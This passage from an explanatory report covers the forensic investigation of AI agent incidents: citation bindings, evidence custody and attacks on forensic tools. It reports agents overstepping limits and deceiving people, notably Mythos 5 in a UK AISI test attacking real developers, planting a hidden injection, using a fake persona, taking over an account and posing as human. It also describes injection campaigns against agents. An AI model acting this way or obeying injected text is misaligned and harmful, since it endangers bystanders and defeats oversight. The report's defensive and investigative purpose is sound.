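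They chose 96 runs without regard to whether an attack had worked, and 64 of these contained a suitable action. From each of the 64 they took one action and one value in it, such as an account number. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, then played the investigator. For each value they had to answer three questions, or reply that the evidence was insufficient:

- Does the value appear in the user's own request?
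- Which earlier records contain it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite for this action?

The correct answer to the citation question is

cited sources = (earlier records that contain the value) ∩ (records that the agent's labels refer to),

where ∩ means the records that are in both groups. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer this question without the table of bindings. In the other 36 the answer was clear without it, for instance because the agent had listed no inputs.

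In the case Yun and colleagues call rcase-001, the agent read a bill, paid the account number on it, and cited "in-3". "In-3" is the bill, and a row in the table supports this finding by linking "in-3" to the result of the file read. Without the table, the right answer is that the evidence is insufficient, because nothing in the tool log or the agent's explanation establishes what "in-3" refers to. Sonnet identified it as the bill both with and without the table.

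### Right answers without support

To separate these two situations, Yun and colleagues scored each answer in several ways:

- **Agreement:** the answer matches the complete record, including parts the model could not see.
- **Grounded correctness:** the answer is exactly what the supplied records justify. If they don't settle the question, only "insufficient evidence" is correct.
- **Justified abstention:** the model answers "insufficient evidence", and this is correct.
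- **Unsupported claim:** the model gives a definite answer that the supplied records can't justify.

Every grounded answer is either a supported finding or a justified abstention. In rcase-001, Sonnet's answer matches the complete record in both versions, but it is grounded only when the table is included.

These are the results for the 28 cases that needed the table:

| Model | Table supplied | Justified abstentions | Supported findings | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were right |
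|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Across all 64 cases, adding the table raised the number of Sonnet's grounded answers from 26 to 49, while the number that agreed with the complete record rose only from 46 to 49. Luna's grounded answers rose from 38 to 49, and its agreement from 43 to 49. The table made the models somewhat more accurate, but its main effect was to supply evidence for answers they were already giving, which a test that scored only agreement would not have measured.

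The 22 right answers out of 26 may have been reasonable inferences rather than luck, because there was often probably only one plausible record. But without the table, nobody could have told which four answers were wrong, or which nine of Luna's 21. An investigator can still report such an inference, as long as the report calls it one.

Agreement between two models is a poor check on whether the evidence supports a finding. In 11 cases without the table, Luna and Sonnet gave the same unsupported answer, which happened to be right. Sonnet gave unsupported answers even though, in all 64 cases, it found every earlier record containing the value.

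The agent's explanation seems to have prompted the guessing. In an earlier comparison, Luna and Sonnet both correctly abstained from the citation question in all 64 cases when they had only the tool log. When they also had the agent's explanation and its list of labels, but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported claims and Sonnet made 28. Replacing labels like "in-3" with random strings reduced Luna's unsupported claims in the 28 cases from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

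Even with the table, the records didn't justify 15 of each model's 64 answers. A simple program that matched text, and looked up labels in the table when it was available, made no errors in either case. For questions this narrow, an investigator doesn't need a language model and can use such a program to check a model's answers.

The audit covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank, with one answer per model in each condition. No human investigators took part. Yun and colleagues removed the bindings themselves, so they can't say how often real systems lose them. Most agents don't list their inputs this way unless a developer asks them to.

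A supported citation shows which record the agent named, but not which record made it act. In a separate set of 54 attacks, four led to unauthorised actions that Yun and colleagues could link to an earlier input. In all four, the agent's list for its first unauthorised action omitted the input that carried the attack, although in two the agent had cited that input earlier. An investigator who followed only those citations would have missed the source in all four cases, even with a perfect table.

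Yun and colleagues recommend keeping each finding with the action it concerns, the records supplied and the records it relies on, so that a later reviewer can check it and change its status if a missing table turns up. Other forensic researchers have similar aims. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) proposes giving every piece of evidence a globally unique identifier instead of a label that has meaning only within one run. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) splits AI-written reports on phones into 612 individual claims and checks each against human-reviewed evidence.

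### Full, partial and no access

The bindings can help only investigators who can get them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that what an investigation can establish depends more on access than on the type of AI system. In their hypothetical case, a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction, and three parties investigate.

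| Access | Investigator in the example | Evidence within reach | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (white-box) | The model's provider | Weights, training data and records of the running system | Links the behaviour to poisoned training examples, with high confidence |
| Partial (grey-box) | The firm using the model | Prompts, logs, tool calls, stored documents and settings | Finds that a suspicious stored document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, with medium confidence |
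| Inputs and outputs only (black-box) | A regulator | Questions, answers, timing and whatever others hand over | Shows that the harm is systematic but can't separate a faulty model from hostile input, with low confidence |

The ranking suits this example because the cause lies in the training data. In a prompt injection, the most important evidence is usually the hostile text and the log of what the agent did with it. The firm is more likely than the provider to have both. A provider with the weights but without the electricity bill could not explain the payment. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that access is often fragmented in this way in practice. Full access still helps with context attribution and with finding a hidden fault in the model that would explain the action without any injection.

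They also warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate, so the example partly assumes the provider's high confidence. Nobody has yet tested their framework on a collection of real investigations.

### Integrity and custody

To be usable as evidence, a record needs proof that nobody has altered it and a history of who has held it. When investigators collect a file, they normally compute its cryptographic hash, a short string that will almost certainly change if the file does. They also log every transfer from one person to another.

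With full access, investigators can hash and sign the model's weights and training data, which don't change in normal use. With partial access, much of the evidence does change in normal use, so they have to preserve dated copies of the logs, settings, agent memory and document store. If they can see only inputs and outputs, they can keep transcripts, times and the version number the provider reports, and should ask the provider early to preserve the rest.

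A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. If the fraudster replaced the doctored bill with a clean one before the investigator copied it, the hash will match the clean bill.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend collecting the most short-lived evidence first. They rank the working memory of the AI processors as the shortest-lived, followed by the assembled context and network traffic in transit. Logs, document stores and agent memory last longer, and weights and training data last longest. The party that first notices the harm often has trouble getting either kind of evidence, because the short-lived evidence is often gone unless someone was already recording it, and the durable evidence usually belongs to the provider.

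### Can anyone reproduce the result?

A second investigator should be able to repeat a test and get the same result, and control over the model makes a large difference to whether they can. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes sending identical requests with the same random seed to a model that another company hosted. None of four comparable outputs matched the original, while all 34 matched on a system the researchers controlled. The hosted sample is tiny, and the service may have ignored the seed, but an outside investigator usually couldn't tell whether it had.

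*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a larger test by Thinking Machines Lab. At temperature zero, one prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, all identical up to the 102nd token. When the company made the calculations independent of how many requests the server was handling at once, all 1,000 answers were the same. A provider can therefore make exact replay possible, but only on the same hardware and software version.

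If exact replay isn't possible, the paper recommends first measuring how much the results vary when nothing has changed, and not reporting any effect smaller than that variation. For example, if the rate of bad payments differs by five percentage points between two batches of identical runs, a five-point drop after removing the bill is not evidence that the bill caused the bad payments.

The investigator also has to know that the model in the test is the one that made the payment. Providers can update or retire a model without notice, or substitute a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave output that didn't statistically match the original model. A customer requests a model by name, but nothing in the exchange proves which model produced the text they receive.

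Some researchers identify models by their behaviour. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) compares a programming agent's recorded actions with reference samples from the model the service claims to use. The paper describes the result as evidence about that claim, not proof of which weights the service runs. Such a test also examines the model in use when the test is run, which may be weeks after the incident.

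Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between a behaviour and the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. This would be a binding for the whole system, much as Yun and colleagues' table is for single citations. Without it, a regulator may run a sound test on the wrong model.

### AI findings in court

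US courts haven't settled how to treat a finding that comes from an AI tool. Existing rules require an expert witness who relies on the tool to show that it is reliable, but they leave a gap for other witnesses. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

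The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would require AI output offered without an expert to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Except in exceptional circumstances, whoever offers the output would still need an expert to explain how the system produced it. In May 2026, after mixed public comments, the committee revised the draft and postponed it for further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

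An investigator shouldn't wait for the rule. Producing the file, the log entry and the binding between them lets the court check the finding without trusting the model. An investigator who can show only that a model identified the bill as the source will struggle to answer questions about reliability.

### When the evidence attacks the investigator's tools

An investigator who gives a hijacked agent's log to another language model may expose that model to an instruction that has already worked once. Suspects can also plant text on their own devices for an AI tool to find after the police seize the devices.

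Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, sort the ways of interfering with an investigation into five techniques:

- **Destruction:** wiping evidence before anyone examines it.
- **Hiding:** keeping it where the examiner or tool won't find it.
- **Obstruction:** making it impossible to process fully, for example by overloading a tool.
- **Modification:** changing or inventing evidence so that it supports a false conclusion.
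- **Injection:** planting content that takes control of the tool reading it.

Suspects used most of these techniques long before AI, but language models make a new form of injection possible because they can obey instructions written in ordinary sentences. The right label for planted text therefore depends on who reads it. If a suspect plants a statement that a file is irrelevant, a human examiner has a claim to check, but a model may treat the statement as an order.

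The taxonomy also describes where the text is and how the attacker hides it. The most important factor is a "perception gap", in which people, ordinary forensic programs and models get different content from the same file. For example, a document can contain text that is invisible on the page but that a model receives with the rest. An examiner who reviews only the page will see nothing wrong.

Breitinger and colleagues tested three attacks on Gemma 4 12B, a small open model connected to the forensic program Autopsy. They planted a note alongside synthetic evidence on a disk image (a complete copy of a disk) and did not try to hide the note.

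In one test, the disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note with a false identification. When asked whether the case contained any rhinoceros pictures, the model answered no, but it mentioned the note, so an attentive examiner could have caught the error. In a second test, the model searched for a folder it could write to and saved a false report that the disk image was corrupted. In the third, it contacted an outside server, which in a real case could alert the suspect. Its reasoning shows that it considered whether the note was an attack but complied anyway.

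These were single runs, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they work. For an attack to work, the model had to find the note, which it often didn't, and then follow it. Writing files and contacting a server also required permissions that Autopsy's own connection doesn't give, so the researchers had to add them. Some other small models followed the instructions in at least one of the attacks, but larger models did so less often, and the researchers haven't yet tested the leading commercial ones.

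They propose several precautions:

- Give the tool read-only access to the evidence, and confine anything it writes to one case folder.
- Cut it off from the network, or allow only the local services it needs.
- Mark everything from the evidence as untrusted data, preferably in the software that passes it to the model.
- Before starting, plant a harmless test instruction to see whether the setup obeys it.
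- Let the model see the original material, such as the photographs themselves.

Only the last of these has been tested. When the models could view the photographs, one of the two the researchers tried noticed that the note contradicted them, but the other did not. Restricting permissions protects the examiner's computer but does not make the conclusion more reliable, so the researchers advise treating the model's output as a hypothesis to verify.

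Security teams face the same problem, because many log entries contain text an intruder chose, such as the user name in a failed login. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added instructions to synthetic log entries that recorded attacks, then had GPT-4o-mini analyse them. On average, the injections succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest of four setups. Summaries were the most vulnerable. One kind of injection distorted 96% of them without defences and 38% with the strongest setup, usually by getting the model to omit the attack or play it down. A check that looked only for entries wrongly labelled harmless would have missed nearly all of these distortions. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, so current models would probably have lower rates, but omissions are hard to notice with any model.

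Real malware already contains text aimed at AI analysis tools. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a sample from June 2025 whose embedded instruction failed against both OpenAI models the firm tried. Attempts described in 2026 were more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program that the firm links to North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis, but SentinelLABS doesn't report whether they worked on any real tool. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, describes spyware padded with text about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently so that a model's safety training would make it refuse to read further.

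An analyst can at least tell from a refusal that something is wrong, but a false conclusion may give no such sign. Schneier notes in his post that ordinary pattern matching and observing what the program does still work on the spyware. Such methods should also work on an agent's log. A program that only searches the log for an account number and looks up a label in a table, like the one in Yun and colleagues' audit, cannot obey a sentence it finds in the log.

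## Identifying who planted the instruction

Suppose the investigator has good evidence that an instruction in the bill file diverted the payment. The bank and the police will want to know who put it there. The investigator can seldom tell from the text itself, and so has to trace the instruction through records that other organisations hold.

### From the text to a person

If the doctored bill came as an email attachment, the mail server should have a record of the address that sent it, and the email provider may know who opened that account. Someone else may have paid that person to send the file. Each of these steps needs separate evidence and can go wrong for different reasons.

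| To identify | An investigator needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The document | The exact text the agent read, and when it read it | Someone may have replaced or deleted the text since |
| The page or message that carried it | A web address, email headers or an upload record | The owner of a page may not have written everything on it |
| The account | The site's record of who posted or edited the text | An attacker can hijack an account or open one in a false name |
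| The person | Connection addresses, devices, payment details | Anonymity networks, shared computers and stolen identities |
| The sponsor | Payments, messages, servers used in several attacks | Attackers copy each other and may plant clues to incriminate someone else |

Instructions on web pages are hard to trace because a page often has several authors. Visitors write comments, advertising companies supply ads, and an intruder may have added a script. Google's security staff searched public web pages for injected instructions and found an elaborate one that an automated search-marketing tool had apparently generated and inserted into a site's text. The business that owns such a site may not know the instruction is there.

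The owner of an account used in an attack may be innocent too. *Pythagora-io/GPT-pilot Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) describes an attack of 8 June 2026 on gpt-pilot, a popular open-source programming tool. The attacker took over a co-founder's GitHub account and used it to add code that steals passwords and access keys, so anyone who relied on the account name would have blamed the co-founder. An automatic style checker rejected the code twice because it was badly formatted, and the attacker gave up.

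An attacker can also open a new account in someone else's name. TechRadar's *GitHub projects are being targeted with malicious action* reports on suspicious code changes that appeared to come from a researcher named Bell. There was no working malware behind them, and TechRadar considers it plausible that someone wanted to damage Bell's reputation. An injected instruction could also be used to damage a reputation. If someone finds a hidden instruction for agents to recommend a company, the company is an obvious suspect, but a competitor could have planted the instruction to get it into trouble.

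Some accounts are run by AI agents rather than people. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent that contributed code to open-source projects and then emailed their maintainers to sell consulting services. It disclosed that it was an AI only when it wrote to Nolan Lawson, an engineer at the security company Socket. Its emails had passed the standard authentication checks, which can confirm that a domain authorised a message but not who or what wrote it.

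Investigators sometimes identify a group without naming any of its members. After a breach of GitHub's internal systems in May 2026, the security company Sophos recovered a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker remote access) from an affected computer. Sophos's initial analysis suggests that the same program appeared in an earlier attack attributed to a group called TeamPCP. Malware can be copied, but this backdoor runs only commands signed with a private key. The same people therefore probably control any two samples that accept the same key, since a copycat without the key couldn't send them commands. An injected instruction contains nothing comparable, so it works just as well for anyone who copies it.

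### Two accounts in the Trivy attack

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw spent about a week attacking open-source projects on GitHub, including some from Microsoft and Datadog. daily.dev describes it as an autonomous bot powered by AI. It used five techniques, one of them prompt injection, and ran its own code on at least five of its seven targets.

The worst damage was to Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. The attacker got in through a weakness in the project's automated build process, not by deceiving an agent, but the maintainers faced the same problem of getting from an account to an actor. Robert gives a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer helped to establish from GitHub's audit logs:

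- **27 February, 00:18 UTC:** an account proposes a code change and closes it immediately, which starts the automated build.
- **27 February, 12:01:** someone begins using a stolen access token, a kind of password for programs.
- **28 February, 03:17:** hackerbot-claw proposes a change of its own and closes it.
- **1 March, 00:14:** a script deletes years of releases. Within a quarter of an hour, the attacker has also renamed the repository and put an empty decoy in its place.

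The unauthorised activity began 15 hours before hackerbot-claw proposed its change, so an investigator who started with that famous account and looked only at what it did openly would have picked the wrong entry point. By the time Robert wrote, GitHub had deleted the account behind the first change.

The maintainers still had enough evidence to suggest that both accounts belonged to the same actor. The logs contained a country code, the name the connecting software reported, and a hash of the access token. Many people share a country and a type of software, and an attacker can fake both. The hash is more specific, because two requests with the same hash almost certainly used the same token. But a thief can pass on a stolen token, so even a perfect match would not identify a particular person.

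According to daily.dev, every attack in the campaign also used the same method to contact an outside server. This is another reason to attribute the attacks to one actor, and it gives investigators a lead, since a hosting company may know who rented the server. None of this evidence can establish whether hackerbot-claw was autonomous, because a person running a few scripts could have left the same log entries.

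### Injected instructions on public web pages

While Trivy's maintainers had obvious damage to investigate, several companies have searched the web for injected instructions whether or not anyone had complained about them. Their reports are the best public evidence of what attackers do outside laboratories, though they contain much more information about the texts than about who wrote them.

Google's study is the easiest to assess because it used a public archive, Common Crawl, which publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google first searched these for phrases typical of injections, then had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People then reviewed the results. Most matches from a simple search were harmless, because research papers, teaching material and security articles quote injections as examples.

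Some of the remaining texts were pranks to change an assistant's tone, and some were requests from site owners about how to summarise their pages. Others promoted a business or were meant to keep AI crawlers away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the reader's files.

Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it doesn't give the number of pages. The category may have grown from 25 pages to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases will miss unusual wording.

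Google's categories describe what a text would do if an agent obeyed it, which is not always what the author intended. A command to delete files counts as malicious, yet Google thought most of the authors were individuals running experiments or pranks, and it named none of them. Google also examined the pages, not the agents that read them, so the study can't show whether any of the texts harmed anyone.

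*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on data from the company's own monitoring. Unit 42 published it on 3 March 2026, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, and catalogued 22 techniques for building injections into web pages. The catalogue helps readers recognise an attack, but it doesn't show how common the attacks are or how often they succeed. According to OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, Unit 42 also classified attackers' aims by severity, from minor disruption to the destruction of critical data. As with Google's categories, a severe aim isn't evidence that anyone suffered the harm.

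One of Unit 42's cases was the first it had seen of someone using an injection to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. The advertiser is a suspect because it would benefit from the approval, but an agency or a hired marketer may have built the page. People also address instructions to AI systems for legitimate reasons. Unit 42's own article, for example, opens with a warning to AI readers not to follow the commands it quotes.

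Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found ten injections on live websites, with aims that included fraud, deleting data and stealing access keys. Ten examples are too few to estimate how common such pages are. Several domains used the same templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

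Copying could explain the shared templates equally well, since anyone can take an example from a security blog. To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need to compare details that people have less reason to copy, such as domain registrations, hosting accounts and payment addresses.

### A page that asks agents for money

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns with a clearer criminal purpose. In one, a website posed as the documentation for a Python software library that doesn't exist. It targeted programming assistants looking for that library, according to Paganini's *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (2026). The site asked for a small cryptocurrency payment, 0.0012 ether. In the other, a site imitated the cryptocurrency platform DeBank (SecurityWeek, *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents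 Into Making Crypto Payments*). Both campaigns manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find the sites, and hid instructions where human visitors wouldn't see them.

Reports differ on whether anyone lost money. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. But SC Media reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, none of them for the 0.0012 ether listed on the page. Those payments could have come from another scam or from something unrelated. Even a payment of the listed amount wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it, because the sites can also trick people, as Paganini notes.

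Zscaler also ran an agent with a browser and payment tools in an isolated environment to see which models the page would fool. Such a test can show that the attack is feasible, but not that it has had a victim. Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects that the attackers kept the price between $1 and $5 to stay below agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. If so, victims may not notice a loss, and a lack of complaints would not show that the page never worked.

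The wallet is probably the best lead to the author. Unlike the hidden text, it has a public record of Ether payments, so an investigator can follow the money from wallet to wallet. If the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, the exchange may have the account holder's name, although criminals also use accounts that belong to other people.

Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint, Zscaler and Google all sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to make injection look like a growing danger. Outsiders also can't repeat a count that relies on a company's private data. Neither fact makes their examples false. Google was candid about how crude most of its findings were, and the evidence from the wallet makes Zscaler's case look less serious. The reports lack figures for how many agents visited the pages and how many followed the instructions, so nobody can calculate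 a rate of successful attacks in ordinary use.

### When the attacker is an AI agent

In July 2026, a student and a software maintainer stopped an attacker that turned out to be an AI model in a government test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models for the British government, was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

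AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

In *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding describes the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional network and found coincidental matches with two real developers. It wrongly concluded that the simulated network would automatically install updates from one of their projects, myNetwork, so it opened a GitHub account under a false name and offered the project a bug fix containing hidden malware.

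The agent also planted its own prompt injection in a GitHub discussion. It hid the instruction in a comment that the web page doesn't display but that programming agents can read. The instruction targeted three well-known programming agents and would have made them download and run a script.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the bug fix contained malware. The agent denied it, changed the code and argued with him. It then used a second account to support its side of the argument. Carrier Management (2026), which carries a Reuters report, identifies this persona as Lena Brandt, an engineer supposedly based in Germany. The replies made Demir wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude for a second opinion, and both checks confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer rejected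 the change.

### What the maintainer could have known

The maintainer could confirm that the code was malicious by reading it or running it somewhere safe, as Demir did. That was enough to reject it, regardless of who had written it.

There were also signs that the contributor was dishonest. When Demir exposed the malware, the agent edited its earlier posts, rewrote the code's history and described the malware as an accident left over from development. Anyone who had saved the first version could have compared it with the edited one. The second account's timely support was suspicious, but the agent had spaced the comments to make the two accounts look unrelated. Real users sometimes join a discussion to defend a useful change, so the timing alone couldn't have proved that one actor controlled both accounts.

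GitHub could have compared the two accounts' connections, which the maintainer couldn't see. But SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that agents in the test used Tor, an anonymity network, and other proxy services to help create false accounts. GitHub's records might therefore have led only to one of those services.

The maintainer could not have learned from the discussion that the attacker was an AI, or that a British government institute was running it. Demir was right about the code, but OODA Loop's *How a Texas student blew the whistle* reports that he thought he had caught a human hacker and was shocked when AISI contacted him.

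AISI could identify the attacker because it had the agent's log. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. Staff checked the agent's activity, found the malicious code on GitHub, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They later reviewed 212,840 messages from the 122 runs. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI did not monitor the agents' actions in real time, so an agent that had not used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

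In a case Gooding describes, an account name was not enough to identify which agent had acted, even with all the logs. Mythos 5 left a GitHub access token in a public file during one run. Agents in other runs, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, found the token, took over the account, and left one another instructions in a shared repository. When GitHub suspended the account, Mythos 5 appealed and posed as a human. To attribute an action by that account, an investigator would have to match it to a tool call in a particular run.

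### Whether the agent knew its target was real

Tracing the account to a person in the usual way leads to the AISI team that ran the test, but nobody on the team had asked for the attack. AISI had told the agent to solve the challenge without telling it to keep away from real people. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, a mistake in the prompt also ruled out the intended way in. AISI thinks this may have contributed, though agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were correct.

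An investigator would want to know what a human attacker intended. In the case of Mythos 5, AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people, according to the technical report Willison quotes. The model called them "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which it judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real".

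AISI studied the question in more detail and published a summary on 23 October (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments. The researchers took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was live. They then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools, so that it could do no harm.

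With all 16 additions, the model went ahead with the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when asked directly, it was already more likely than not to say, with only about four additions, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five of the other six models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

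An investigator therefore can't determine what an agent was trying to do by asking it afterwards. The reasoning in the log may not help much either. Depending on the model, the reasoning included a mention of possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the sessions in which the model attacked. These replays used simulated tools and edited summaries, so the exact rates may not apply to real incidents, but Mythos 5's statements differed greatly from its actions.

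The agent also made a mistake that human investigators could easily make. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude Code, but a person who uses Claude Code would have the same file. When the agent found that a developer's email domain also appeared in the test network's records, it treated the coincidence as a connection. If a name or domain in an injected text matches a real person, an investigator should check how likely a chance match is before treating that person as a suspect.

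Developers can search their own records for such incidents without waiting for a victim to report one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. In a search that nobody outside the company could have run, Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

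## Recording origins in advance and reporting incidents

Anthropic could search its transcripts for break-ins because it had kept them. But an investigator with a transcript must still work out which text led to which action, usually by scoring passages or rerunning the agent. An agent can do part of this work in advance by labeling each piece of data with its origin and copying those labels to anything it makes from that data.

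Security engineers call this information-flow control, and they used it in ordinary software long before LLMs. Most researchers who apply it to agents want to block attacks, but the same labels could also serve as evidence.

### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. In its simplest form, every piece of data is either trusted or untrusted. The system prompt and the user's request start as trusted, and anything an outsider could have written starts as untrusted. For anything the agent makes from other data,

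label of the result = trusted if every input is trusted, otherwise untrusted.

It is hard to tell which parts of its context a model used, so the basic method assumes it used all of them. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. One policy permits an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. Another lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

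A label can also list the people who could have written something. If A, B and C can edit one document and B, C and D can edit another, any of the four could have influenced a summary of both.

In the electricity bill example, the file is untrusted because its contents come from outside. Once a simple agent reads it, the whole context becomes untrusted, and so do the payment call and the payee's account number. The policy then blocks the payment, which stops the theft but would also stop the agent from paying a genuine bill. Costa and colleagues found that many of AgentDojo's banking tasks failed this way because the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions.

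### Hiding the text from the planner

FIDES can avoid some of these failures by storing untrusted text in a variable. The model that plans the agent's actions receives only the variable's name. It can pass the variable to a tool or have a second model, which has no tools, extract information from it. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023.

For the bill, the planner could have the second model extract the account number, then pass it to the payment tool without seeing it. The decision to pay would then be trusted, but the account number would not. An instruction in the file could not make the planner add another payment or change a password, but it might still fool the second model into returning the thief's number. If that happens and the policy covers only the decision to pay, the thief gets the money. If the policy also requires a trusted payee, FIDES blocks genuine bills along with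 doctored ones.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planner writes a complete Python program before any tool runs, using only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which earlier data each value depends on. A file's contents can affect which of the program's branches the agent takes, but cannot add a new one.

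*SPA* (2026) explains that FIDES maintains a label for everything the planner has seen, while CaMeL tags each value with its origin and permitted recipients.

### What an investigator could recover

If someone had saved CaMeL's records, an investigator could start from the thief's account number and follow its dependencies back to the second model's answer and then to the bill file, without reruns or access to the model's probabilities. The program would also show how the planner had interpreted the user's request before any hostile text could reach it. These are inferences from the design. The published tests measure blocked attacks and completed tasks, and none of them involved using the labels to investigate an incident.

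An "untrusted" mark alone would be much less useful, since it shows only that outside data reached the payment. FIDES's variable names would help, because each contains the name of the tool that produced the data and a sequence number. A list of possible writers would give the investigator people to ask about, though it includes everyone who could have edited the file, not just the person who did.

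Labels should be most useful when the harm is delayed. In the version of the fraud where the agent saves the thief's account number as a note and uses it a month later, AgentTracer might find nothing wrong. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, whatever a tool writes to storage inherits the labels of the data it is based on. The note would therefore still be labeled untrusted a month later, even if the agent had written it in its own words.

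Labels can't distinguish the company's account number from the thief's if both are in the same file. Labels can also be wrong. FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description would be labeled trusted, and an investigator who looked only at untrusted material would miss it. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after an injection detector passes it, but they warn against relying too much on such detectors. Such a system could have labeled the EchoLeak email as trusted, since the email got past Microsoft's classifier.

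CaMeL's interpreter also misses some dependencies. Suppose a program sets "overdue" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the bill contains a warning. If there is no warning, "overdue" keeps its trusted label, although its value depended on the bill's contents. An investigator relying on the record would find no link between "overdue" and the bill.

### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed how an origin can be lost between agents that each run CaMeL. In their example, a user asks a main agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. One subagent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The main agent's planner never sees the instruction, but its program pastes the summary containing it into the request telling a second subagent what to send. The second subagent treats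 the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner adds a step to send the email.

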